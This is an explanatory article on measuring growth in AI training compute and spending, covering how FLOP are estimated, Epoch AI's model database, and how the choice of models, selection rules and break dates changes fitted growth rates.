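# How the choice of models and break dates changes estimates of growth in AI compute and spending

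## What a growth rate in AI inputs measures

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI models and chips, found that growth in the computing power used to train the largest models had slowed after about 2018. From the same data, it could not rule out that growth across all notable models had sped up.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different sets of models. Any estimate of growth in AI inputs depends on which models an analyst includes and on the dates the analyst chooses to start, end or split the series. Inputs are the resources that developers put into AI systems, chiefly computation, chips and money. Computation has the longest record, going back to the 1950s, so it is the easiest input for learning the methods for measuring growth. The same arithmetic works for dollars and chips.

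### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

A model such as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model over and over and adjusts the parameters as it goes. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point, and GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ of them. (FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed, and chip makers quote it for their products.)

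The count normally covers only the run that produced the finished model. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) says this is because researchers rarely publish how much compute they used for experiments along the way. A lab could double its experimental compute without changing the count.

Even what counts as part of the final training run is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission (2025) needs a definition because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pass a compute threshold. Under its guidelines, developers count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples they later discard, but can leave out exploratory research and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns.

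Analysts have two main ways of arriving at the number. One is to count operations from the model's design and its data. Passing one piece of data forward through a network costs about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, costs about twice as much again. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, that is because each layer needs two separate calculations, one for its own weights and one for the signal it hands back to the layer before. Two plus four makes six, and for the transformer networks behind most language models this gives a simple rule:

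C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed, counting repeats. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those P counts only the active parameters.

The other way starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical speed that the run achieved. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

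The two methods give similar estimates for a well-documented model. Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by counting operations. Its developers also reported about 1.7 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Using 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed 40% utilisation, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 8% lower. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis that introduced both methods, applied them to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on two gaming graphics cards for five to six days. It found about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations and 5 × 10¹⁷ from the hardware.

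Utilisation is the weak point in these estimates. *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database, gives a usual range of 30–50% for large runs, though Epoch AI prefers to count operations where the details allow it. In a separate analysis of research spending, Epoch AI assumed 15–35% for ordinary pre-training and only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the run generating answers. The assumed rate can change the estimate considerably. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a pair of language models, estimates the large model's compute using utilisation rates measured on the small one. The result, 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, is about 2.2 times what a flat 30% assumption would have given.

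An error of that size biases a growth rate only if the error changes over time. If every figure in a series is double the true value, the ratio between one year and the next is still correct. But suppose analysts assume 40% utilisation throughout, while the true figure falls from 40% to 20% over five years. Their estimates would overstate the annual growth factor by about 15%, so a true rate of 4.2x per year would look like 4.8x.

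### The database and its landmarks

Most published estimates of compute growth draw on one source, Epoch AI's database of AI models. It began as the dataset of 123 milestone systems gathered for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) and has since grown to 3,731 models. Epoch staff find models through literature reviews, conference proceedings, news and a weekly automated search, and describe the list as non-exhaustive. They flag 1,128 models as notable, for reasons such as a state-of-the-art result, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or wide use. Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models (38%) have a figure for training compute.

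Each entry also carries a confidence label. "Confident" means the true value probably lies within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. GPT-4, one of the most cited points in charts of AI compute, is labeled Speculative because Epoch had to estimate its compute from second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

A few entries serve again and again as places to start or split a series. The compute figures here come from a table of notable models that Epoch AI published with its trend since 2010:

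- **September 2012: AlexNet**, from the University of Toronto, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Many accounts date the deep learning era from it.
- **October 2015 to October 2017: AlphaGo**, DeepMind's series of Go-playing programs. The first version stands at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the one listed in January 2016 at 1.9 × 10²¹.
- **May 2020: GPT-3**, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.
- **November 2022: ChatGPT**, OpenAI's chatbot. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, stands at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

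The year 2018 has no such event attached to it. It became a break date because a statistical fit put it there.

The table lists AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned by playing itself, at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An earlier Epoch AI survey of large models put it above 10²³, at least 150 times higher. Most of the computing behind AlphaGo Zero went into simulating games to produce training data, so its estimate depends more than most models' on what counts as training.

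### From scattered points to one rate

The simplest growth rate is based on only two models and the time between them, so it can change a lot when the estimate for either model is revised. AlphaGo Zero came just over five years after AlexNet. The older estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute implies growth of at least 11x per year between the two, while the newer one implies just over 4x.

A log-linear fit spreads the weight over many models. The analyst plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its release date and draws the straight line that passes closest to the points:

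log₁₀ C = a + b × t + e

In this formula, t is the date in years, a sets the height of the line, b is its slope, and e is each model's distance above or below the line. The usual method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared distances. The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year.

Authors report that slope in three units, so a reader who compares papers has to convert. If the slope b is in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, the input grows by a factor of 10 to the power b each year and doubles every 12 × 0.301 / b months, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For example, Epoch AI found that compute for the largest models grew 4.2x per year after 2018. The base-10 logarithm of 4.2 is 0.62, so compute grew by 0.62 OOM per year and doubled every 12 × 0.301 / 0.62 = 5.8 months.

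Published growth rates vary widely. The slowest in the table below is Sevilla and colleagues' estimate for the period before deep learning, and the fastest is OpenAI's estimate from 2018. The two current rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026.

| Series | Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone models, 1952–2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1.5x | 0.17 | 21.3 months |
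| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5x | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Ten largest models at each release, after 2018 (Epoch AI) | 4.2x | 0.62 | 5.8 months |
| Frontier language models (top 5), since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Selected large results, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) | 11.5x | 1.06 | 3.4 months |

Rounding can mislead. Sevilla and colleagues give the pre-2010 rate as 0.2 OOM per year, which taken literally would mean a doubling every 18 months rather than every 21. A rate rounded to 0.6 OOM per year could be anything from 3.5x to 4.5x a year.

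A trend can be split into its causes because their growth rates multiply (or, in orders of magnitude, add). Epoch AI started from the hardware formula and fitted separate lines for frontier models released since 2018. It found that the number of chips grew 1.69x per year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Together these multiply to about 3.6x, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch measured directly. The figures differ because developers disclose different details for different models, so each line is fitted to a slightly different sample.

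A single slope also doesn't show how widely the points scatter. Epoch's fit to 428 notable models since 2010 gives 4.7x per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. That interval describes uncertainty in the slope, not the spread of the models. Release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in (log) compute. For November 2022, the table lists GPT-3.5 at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Mogrifier RLSTM, a small DeepMind language model, at 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The gap is more than seven orders of magnitude, equal to nearly eleven years of growth at the trend rate. With that much spread in a single month, the choice of models could move the fitted line.

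### Steady growth and faster growth

On a chart with a linear scale, constant growth of 4.2x per year looks like a sudden acceleration. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 4.2 after one year, 17.6 after two, 74 after three and 311 after four, so the amount added each year rises from about 3 to 13 to 56 to 237. The curve looks flat and then steep, and the apparent turning point moves later if the chart covers more years, even though the growth rate does not change.

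On a logarithmic scale where each step up the axis is a tenfold increase, a series that grows 4.2x per year is a straight line that rises 0.62 of a step each year. A speed-up here means an increase in the slope of that line. If growth went from 4.2x to 6x per year, the slope would rise from 0.62 to 0.78. Bigger models or record spending don't show a speed-up by themselves, because steady exponential growth also produces them.

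Confusing the amount added with the growth rate can also hide a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6x during 2023 and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. The amount added each quarter is still rising steeply, and its curve still bends upwards on a chart with a linear scale, even though the annual growth factor has more than halved.

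### Three shapes of change

When a straight line on the logarithmic scale fits badly, analysts usually try one of three alternatives.

A **kink** is a break where two straight lines with different slopes meet, so the growth rate of compute changes at the break date but its level doesn't jump. The start of the deep learning era looks like a kink. Sevilla and colleagues found that the doubling time fell from about 21 months to about 6 around 2010 to 2012, with no visible jump. Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 hardly changed their result.

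A **discontinuity** is a jump up or down in the trend line at the break date, with or without a change in slope. Something close to this happened in late 2015, when AlphaGo and other corporate projects appeared two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend. Smaller models continued at their old pace, so the jump was visible only among the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues therefore drew a second line above the first, though they said they were not confident in the division.

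In **hyperbolic growth**, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so the line on the logarithmic scale curves upwards throughout, with no break date. Each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest case, if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. The total time approaches four years, at which point the formula gives an infinite quantity. A real series might follow the formula for a while, but it cannot do so all the way to that point.

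Epoch AI fitted all three shapes, along with a straight line, in its 2024 analysis. In the tables, it labels the kink "discrete acceleration" even where the second slope is lower, which can mislead a reader looking for evidence of a speed-up. The shapes also differ in flexibility. A straight line needs two numbers, a height and a slope, while a kink needs two more and a discontinuity three more. The extra numbers let a line fit the points at least as closely whether or not anything changed, so a closer fit alone is weak evidence of a change.

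A forecast depends heavily on whether compute jumped once or its growth rate changed. On a trend of 4.2x per year, a one-off tenfold jump means that compute reaches every later level about 19 months sooner, and growth then continues at the same rate. A kink from 4.2x to 5x per year would take about 13 years to raise compute to ten times the old trend, but the gap would keep widening for as long as the faster growth lasted.

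## Choosing which models count

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA-65B, a language model trained with 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. No earlier Meta model had used as much compute, so it belongs in any series of that company's largest models. But Google's Minerva had used about five times as much the year before. Based on Epoch AI's table of notable models, LLaMA-65B ranked eleventh by training compute among all models released up to that day, so an analyst who counts only the ten largest would leave it out.

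Published growth rates are based on several rules for choosing which models to count. Some select the largest models of each period, while others select by importance, subject, developer or a fixed amount of compute.

### Following the largest models

The simplest way to follow the largest models is to keep only those that used more compute than every model before them. This measures growth in the compute used for the largest training run, but it leaves very few data points. In Epoch AI's table, only ten models set a record between May 2020 and September 2025, starting with GPT-3 and ending with xAI's Grok 4. None did in the 14 months between Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and xAI's Grok 3. AlexNet doesn't qualify because a Google image model had used slightly more compute two months earlier.

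With so few points, one wrong entry can change which other models count. The same table lists FLAN 137B, a Google language model from September 2021, at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that figure proved far too high, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, both from later that year, would become record-setters.

Sevilla and colleagues advised against fitting trends to record-setting models because outliers are likely to dominate the records, but they did so as a check on their main results. For 2016 to 2022, their regression gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero and 7.5 months without them, though they describe the 8.5-month trend in the text as a one-year doubling. Dropping the two models raised the number of records from seven to nine, because later models no longer had to exceed AlphaGo Zero's compute to count.

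A running top-N rule keeps each model that was among the N largest when it was released, even if bigger models later push it down the ranking. With N = 1 this is the record rule, and a larger N keeps more models. Epoch AI chose N = 10 for its 2024 analysis because the result was less sensitive to outliers and small models, and because the sample came closer to its researchers' idea of the frontier.

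An unusually large model takes up one place in the top ten without greatly increasing the compute other models need to qualify, but closely related models can take up several places. Four of the ten models ahead of LLaMA-65B, including Minerva, were versions of PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Counting the four as one would move LLaMA-65B from eleventh to eighth. Epoch AI tries to limit this overlap by entering the version of a model that used the most compute, but it adds other versions that are notable in their own right. The ranking also relies on having a compute figure for every large model, because a smaller model takes the place of any whose figure is missing.

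Another option is to set the compute threshold relative to the current record. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, kept models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI later described the rule as "within a 10%" of the record, which could be read as requiring at least 90% of the record. In February 2023, Minerva held the record at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lohn's rule would admit any model above 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, including LLaMA-65B, while the stricter reading would require about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

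The weak point of Lohn's rule is that the record holder sets the threshold for every other model until something beats it. For example, the revision to AlphaGo Zero's compute estimate changes whether GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from February 2019, counts. The older estimate of more than 10²³ FLOP would put the threshold above 10²² from October 2017, which would exclude GPT-2 because it used 1.9 × 10²¹. On the current estimate, AlphaGo Zero never held the record and the threshold was 8.7 × 10²⁰ when GPT-2 came out, so GPT-2 counts. Lohn, who found a slowdown among the models he kept, noted that the trend across all models might be smoother.

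Sevilla and colleagues compared each model with others of its time instead of with the record. They calculated a z-score:

z = (log₁₀ C − m) / s

A model's z-score is z = (log₁₀ C − m)/s, where C is its training compute, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of log₁₀ C among models published around the same time. From 2016 on, a model with z of at least 0.76 counted as "large-scale". If log compute followed a bell curve, about 22% of models would pass. The cutoff was meant to separate flagship corporate projects, such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, from ordinary research models.

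The figure of 0.76 has no independent justification. The researchers looked at the plot, decided which models seemed to belong to a separate group, and then chose a threshold that reproduced their decision. They disclosed this and listed 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including the image generator DALL-E and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2.

They also tried lower thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 raised the number of large-scale models from 20 to 32, but the doubling time for 2016 to 2022 only rose from 10.3 to 11.6 months (about 2.2x and 2.0x growth per year). The exact threshold therefore had little effect on the growth estimate within that range. Trying nearby thresholds can't show whether the large models really form a separate group.

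The z-score also depends on how many small models the database contains. Suppose the models around some date average 10²¹ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The threshold for large-scale models is then 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. If researchers add enough small models to lower the average to 10²⁰·⁵ FLOP, with the same spread, the threshold falls to 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Some medium-sized models would then count as large-scale even though their compute estimates hadn't changed. The comparison group also includes models published later, so a recent model's status can change as new ones come out.

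### Selecting by importance, subject or developer

The set of all notable models is much broader and is meant to cover the models that mattered to the field, whatever their size. For its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI had compute figures for 333 notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in 2022. The estimated growth in compute changed little with the larger sample, from 4.4x to 4.1x per year.

The definition of "notable" has changed since then. By June 2026 Epoch AI had raised the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 in its documentation, although its page for exploring the data still gave the old figure after that. Under the current criteria, a model also qualifies if training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% as much as training the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

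The cost test partly selects notable models by size, because expensive models tend to use a lot of compute. The cost threshold also rises over time. Once the most expensive model has cost $300 million, a new one needs a budget of $3 million to qualify on cost alone.

Citations take years to build up, so recent models have had little chance to pass a test based on them. Sevilla and colleagues therefore used their own judgment for models from 2020 onward, so they selected older and newer models by different criteria. Coverage is also uneven. In June 2026, Epoch AI's full database held 1,801 language models developed since 2018, but only 131 from 2010 to 2018.

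Some analysts restrict the series to one domain, such as language or vision, so that changes in the mix of fields don't affect the trend. This leaves a smaller sample. For 2009 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of 6.0 months for 25 vision models and 4.8 months for 36 language models. For 13 game-playing systems, the estimate was 4.5 months, but the 95% interval ran from −4.1 to 35.5 months. A negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking, so growth could not be established from these data.

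Domains have also become harder to separate. A model in Epoch AI's database can have several domain labels, and GPT-4 is labeled multimodal, language and vision. The 2024 analysis counted multimodal models like this as language models. An analyst who included only text-only models would leave out some of the largest recent models.

A series can also follow one company. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, keeping models that were at some point among the company's top ten releases by compute. New companies can't affect such a series, but the analyst has to decide what counts as the company. The Google DeepMind series includes models from Google Brain and DeepMind before the two merged in April 2023.

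A much narrower choice is to follow only a company's flagship products. Epoch AI fitted a line to five of OpenAI's flagship GPT models and got 10.9x per year, with a 90% interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. The individual steps explain why the interval is so wide:

| Step | Increase in compute | Time between releases | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | about 105x | 8 months | over 700x |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 165x | 15 months | about 53x |
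| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 70x | 34 months | about 4.5x |

Each new model in the series brought a large increase in compute, but the time between models grew longer, so a single growth rate doesn't describe any of the three steps well. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's wider set of models more representative of how the company had scaled.

### A fixed amount of compute

The remaining rule counts every model above a fixed threshold of training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the page for exploring its database, sets the threshold at 10²³ FLOP and calls the models above it "large-scale". The z-score rule defines "large-scale" differently, so the label can refer to two quite different samples.

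A fixed compute threshold suits regulation because developers can work out before training whether a planned model will cross it. It is also useful for counting the models that have reached a given scale. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements. Developers announced about two such models a month during 2024.

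A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated as a way to track the frontier. At the end of 2020, only three models in Epoch AI's table were above 10²³ FLOP: GPT-3, Google's chatbot Meena and AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5,000 times that much compute. The full database now has 521 models that crossed the threshold or may have, many of them far from the frontier.

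A count of models above 10²³ FLOP also becomes less complete as frontier models use more compute and that level becomes ordinary. Epoch AI cautions that models with less compute are less likely to meet its notability criteria or to have public documentation.

### Growth rates from the same database

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to each of several selections of models from its database. Each selection ends in May 2024 or with the last qualifying model before then.

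| Models counted | Start | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models by the older z-score rule | 2010 | 3.7x | 3.4x to 4.0x |
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Running top 10 | 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta's top models | July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
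| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Running top 10 language models | June 2017 | 10.0x | 8.3x to 12.0x |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | five models | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x |

(For Meta, Epoch AI labels the interval 90% in one place and 80% in another.)

The three series that start in 2010 give the cleanest comparison because only the selection rule differs. The z-score rule and the running top 10 are both meant to follow the largest models, yet they give growth rates of 3.7x and 5.3x a year, and their intervals don't overlap. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of about 690 at the lower rate and about 4,200 at the higher one, so the choice between these rules changes a five-year projection by a factor of six.

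The language series are harder to compare with the rest. Epoch AI started them in June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier notable language models. Their faster growth could come from the choice of field, the later start or both. Language models also started well below the largest models in other fields and had caught up with them by about 2020. Among language models, growth is similar for notable models (9.5x) and the top 10 (10.0x).

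The intervals for single companies are too wide to support much of a ranking. OpenAI's runs from 2.5x to 10.2x, which includes every other central estimate in the table except the one for its own flagship models. Meta's central estimate is 7.1x and Google DeepMind's is 4.9x, but their intervals also overlap, and the two series start three years apart.

The effect of a selection rule can also change with the period. Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for the running top 10. By May 2024 the estimates were closer, at 4.1x and 5.3x. A notable-model rate therefore can't be converted to a frontier rate by a fixed factor.

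A forecaster in 2020 projecting from GPT-3 to March 2023 would have got about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 3.2x per year and 7 × 10²⁵ at 6.9x. GPT-4, which came out that month, falls between the two at 2.1 × 10²⁵. Neither rate was unreasonable, but the choice of rule for selecting models alone made the projections differ by a factor of more than eight.

### How much the choice of N matters

The ten in "running top 10" is arbitrary, so Epoch AI repeated the fit using the running top N for every N from 5 to 20. The estimated growth rate ranged from 5.15x (at N = 11) to 5.44x (at N = 17), and all the intervals overlapped. In a separate analysis of models since 2018, Epoch AI compared N = 5, 10 and 15 and found no statistically significant difference in the growth of training compute.

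Changing the rank cutoff N mostly moves the trend line up or down. Based on the table of notable models, the fifth-largest model at the end of May 2020 had used 2.5 times as much compute as the tenth-largest. The ratio was 4.3 in February 2023 and 1.7 in September 2025. A smaller N therefore raises the line, but the ratio has not risen or fallen steadily enough to change its slope much.

The test's sixteen matching results are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. Every model in the running top 5 is also in the running top 20, so the samples overlap heavily, and any error in the figures for the largest models affects all of them. The published results also start at N = 5, so they don't cover the record-setting rule (N = 1), where a single outlier has the most influence.

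Varying the number of top-ranked models (N) does not test a different kind of selection rule. Growth estimates differ by about 0.3x per year across the range from N = 5 to N = 20, but by 1.6x between the running top 10 and the z-score rule. Choosing N = 8 or N = 12 therefore makes little difference, but switching from a ranking to a z-score or to all notable models needs a separate check.

The choice of N can matter more for questions other than the overall growth rate. When Epoch AI split compute growth into its causes, the number of chips accounted for 48% of growth among the top 5 models and 40% among the top 10.

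### The changing meaning of "frontier"

Epoch AI has narrowed its definition of a "frontier" model from the top 10 by training compute at release to the top 5. It used the top 10 in September 2025, and the documentation for its *Data on AI Models* (2025) still gave that definition in June 2026, when the database held about 3,550 models. Epoch AI had switched to the top 5 by the time the total passed 3,600. The current database has 138 models with the frontier label.

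Epoch AI's changelog records a clarification of the frontier criterion in May 2025 but has no entry for the later switch from ten to five. Someone who downloaded the frontier model data before and after the switch would have two different samples under the same name. The tests of N suggest that the switch alone should have little effect on the estimated growth rate.

Epoch AI has based its headline figures for compute growth on different sets of models. In June 2024, *Machine Learning Trends*, an earlier version of its dashboard, reported that the training compute of frontier models was growing 4–5x per year. Although labeled "frontier", that range summarized several series, including notable models since 2010. In September 2025, Epoch AI featured notable models alone, at 4.4x per year since 2010. (The page behind that figure gives 4.4x in its text but 4.7x in its regression results.) The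 November 2026 dashboard instead follows the top 5 language models since 2020, whose training compute has grown 5x per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

Epoch AI's headline growth rate rose from 4.4x per year in 2025 to 5x in 2026, but the two figures cover different models and periods. Epoch AI had switched from notable models in all fields since 2010 to the top 5 language models since 2020. A closer comparison for the 2026 figure is with the running top 10 language models in the 2024 analysis, which Epoch AI found had grown 5.0x per year since mid-2020, so by that measure the growth rate had not changed.

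## How a selection rule can change the slope by itself

Suppose that every AI developer increased its training compute by exactly 4x per year. An analyst who followed only the largest models could still measure growth of 3x or 8x, because the models that pass a selection rule can drift closer to the typical model or further away from it. In orders of magnitude (OOM) per year:

measured growth = growth of the typical model + change in the gap between the selected models and the typical one

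A rule that always picks models ten times larger than the typical one raises the trend line by one order of magnitude but does not change its slope. The slope changes only if the gap between the selected models and the typical one grows or shrinks over time, which can happen for reasons unrelated to how fast developers are scaling up.

### The largest of a growing number of models

The largest of 100 models is usually bigger than the largest of ten, even when both groups come from the same distribution, because a larger group has more chances to include an extreme one. If the number of models rises each year, the gap between the largest model and the typical one tends to widen too.

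To see how much this matters, suppose that the logarithm of training compute follows a bell curve each year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. (The spread around Epoch AI's 2024 trend for notable models was about 1.8.) The expected maximum of n models, in standard deviations above the mean, is:

E(n) = n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single model falls below x, so Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 models all do. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a general formula that also covers the second-largest value, the third-largest and so on. A University of Washington table lists the expected maximum as 1.54 for ten draws. For 100 draws it is 2.51, half the expected distance between the largest and smallest values in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*.

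Now suppose the typical model's compute grows 4x per year while the number of models per year rises from 10 to 100 over five years.

| | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 10 | 100 |
| Typical model, in OOM above the first year's | 0 | 3.01 |
| Gap to the largest model, in standard deviations | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| The same gap in OOM | 2.31 | 3.76 |
| Largest model, in OOM above the first year's typical model | 2.31 | 6.77 |

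The gap between the largest and the typical model widens by 1.45 orders of magnitude (OOM) over five years, or 0.29 OOM per year. The typical model grows by 0.60 OOM per year, so the largest grows by 0.89 OOM per year, or about 7.8x.

In this example, 7.8x is the correct growth rate for the largest training run, but it does not mean that developers started scaling up faster. It would also be wrong to project 7.8x into years when the number of models is no longer rising. Growth in the largest run then falls back to 4x, and the chart shows a slowdown even though no developer has changed its pace.

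A tenfold rise in five years is faster than any in the historical record. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the number of notable models with known compute had grown 18% per year since 2010. At that rate, ten models would become 23 after five years, and the largest would grow 5.2x per year instead of 4x. The count grew 25% per year up to 2021 and has fallen slightly since. Growth in the count could therefore have added to the growth of the largest models during the 2010s, but it can't explain a speed-up after 2021.

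The calculation also treats training budgets as random draws, but companies choose them deliberately. A company that wants the largest model knows how much compute the current record holder used and plans around it, within the limits of its chip supply and money. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found it unclear whether any standard distribution fits the historical data. The number of developers that can attempt a very large run matters most, and it hasn't risen steadily. Kumar and Manning counted 7 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

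### A thin start

If an analyst starts a running top 10 with no earlier models to compare against, the first ten models all qualify, however small they are.

A top-10 rule can show growth even when compute is flat. Suppose that developers release 20 models a year and never increase their compute, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 OOM as before. After one year, the tenth-largest model is close to the middle of the distribution. After five years, the tenth-largest of 100 models is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The compute needed to enter the top 10 has therefore risen by nearly 1.9 OOM in four years, or 2.9x per year.

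The effect fades as the list fills with large models. It fades sooner when compute is growing quickly, because new models displace the early ones, whatever their size. A list that starts with few models therefore tends to show a steep slope at first and a gentler one later, which looks like a slowdown in growth.

Early AI data are sparse enough that a selection rule could change the slope. In June 2026, Epoch AI's full database had 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. It had 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018 and 536 since then. Sevilla and colleagues had only 20 milestone models for 2010 to 2016, compared with 79 for 2016 to 2022. A running top 10 that started empty in 2010 would have included at least half of those first 20, because the first 10 models would have entered automatically.

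Epoch AI's top-10 series grew 6.9x per year up to June 2020 but 5.3x per year over the whole period to May 2024. Having few models to rank at the start would produce that pattern, but so would a real slowdown. One way to tell them apart is to start the ranking several years before the period of interest and leave those earlier years out of the fit. If the early part of the trend is still steep, the shortage of models probably didn't cause it.

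### Fields that catch up

Compute for notable language models grew 9.5x per year after 2017, and much of that growth probably came from catching up with the largest models in other fields. Language model developers could increase compute quickly by moving to the hardware and budgets that the largest projects elsewhere already used. Once language models reached the overall frontier (the ten largest models across all fields), further growth required larger clusters than anyone had used.

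Suppose that compute at the frontier grows 5x per year and that language models start 100 times below it. To close the gap in three years, they have to grow about 23x per year. If they then grow 5x per year for four more years, their average over the seven years is 9.7x per year, a rate that matches neither period. If growth stays at 5x, projecting that average forward another five years would overestimate their compute by a factor of about 27.

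The data fit this account fairly well. When Epoch AI ranked language models separately and kept the running top 10, a trend with a kink fitted better than a single straight line in 98% of random resamples. The best-fitting date for the kink was June 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3, with a 90% interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after the kink was 5.0x per year, close to the rate for the largest models in all fields.

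The later rate is less certain than the slowdown. Its 90% interval runs from 3.1x to 7.3x, and a version that allows a jump in mid-2020 fits about equally well and gives 6.7x. A single straight line was still the preferred fit for all notable language models, so the evidence for a kink comes only from the largest ones.

An analyst can exclude most of the catch-up period by ranking models by size before filtering them by field. Epoch AI did this in a comparison of Chinese and other models, based on data from January 2025. It took the ten largest models at each date across all fields, then kept only the language and multimodal ones. Most language models from before 2020 dropped out because they were too small to make the overall top ten. If Epoch AI had selected the language models first, those early models would have been ranked only against each other, and many would have stayed in.

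With the filters in this order, models from outside China followed a single trend of 4.8x per year from 2018. That result also depended on Epoch AI's requirement of at least ten models on each side of any break. When Epoch AI lowered the minimum to five, the preferred fit had a break in late 2019 and growth of 4.4x per year afterwards.

### Records move in steps

The compute record stays flat until a new model beats it, then jumps, so a growth rate between two records depends heavily on which jumps fall between them. The rates below use Epoch AI's compute estimates for five models that each held the record when it was released.

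| From | To | Increase | Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Minerva (June 2022) | 8.7x | 25 months | 2.8x |
| Minerva | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 7.8x | 8.5 months | 18x |
| GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 2.4x | 9 months | 3.3x |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 10x | 19 months | 4.3x |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 1,600x | 61 months | 4.2x |

An analyst who compared the first two rows might report that growth had jumped from 2.8x to 18x per year. Someone who looked only at 2024 would find no growth, because no model set a record that year. Over the full five years, the rate is 4.2x per year, close to what Epoch AI found for the running top 10 since 2018.

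The starting model also matters in projections. Epoch AI checked its growth estimates by projecting forward from GPT-3. Growth of 4x to 5x per year gave 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, and Gemini Ultra came out that month at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Projecting from Minerva at the same rates would have given only 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 was a good starting point because it happened to lie close to the long-run trend.

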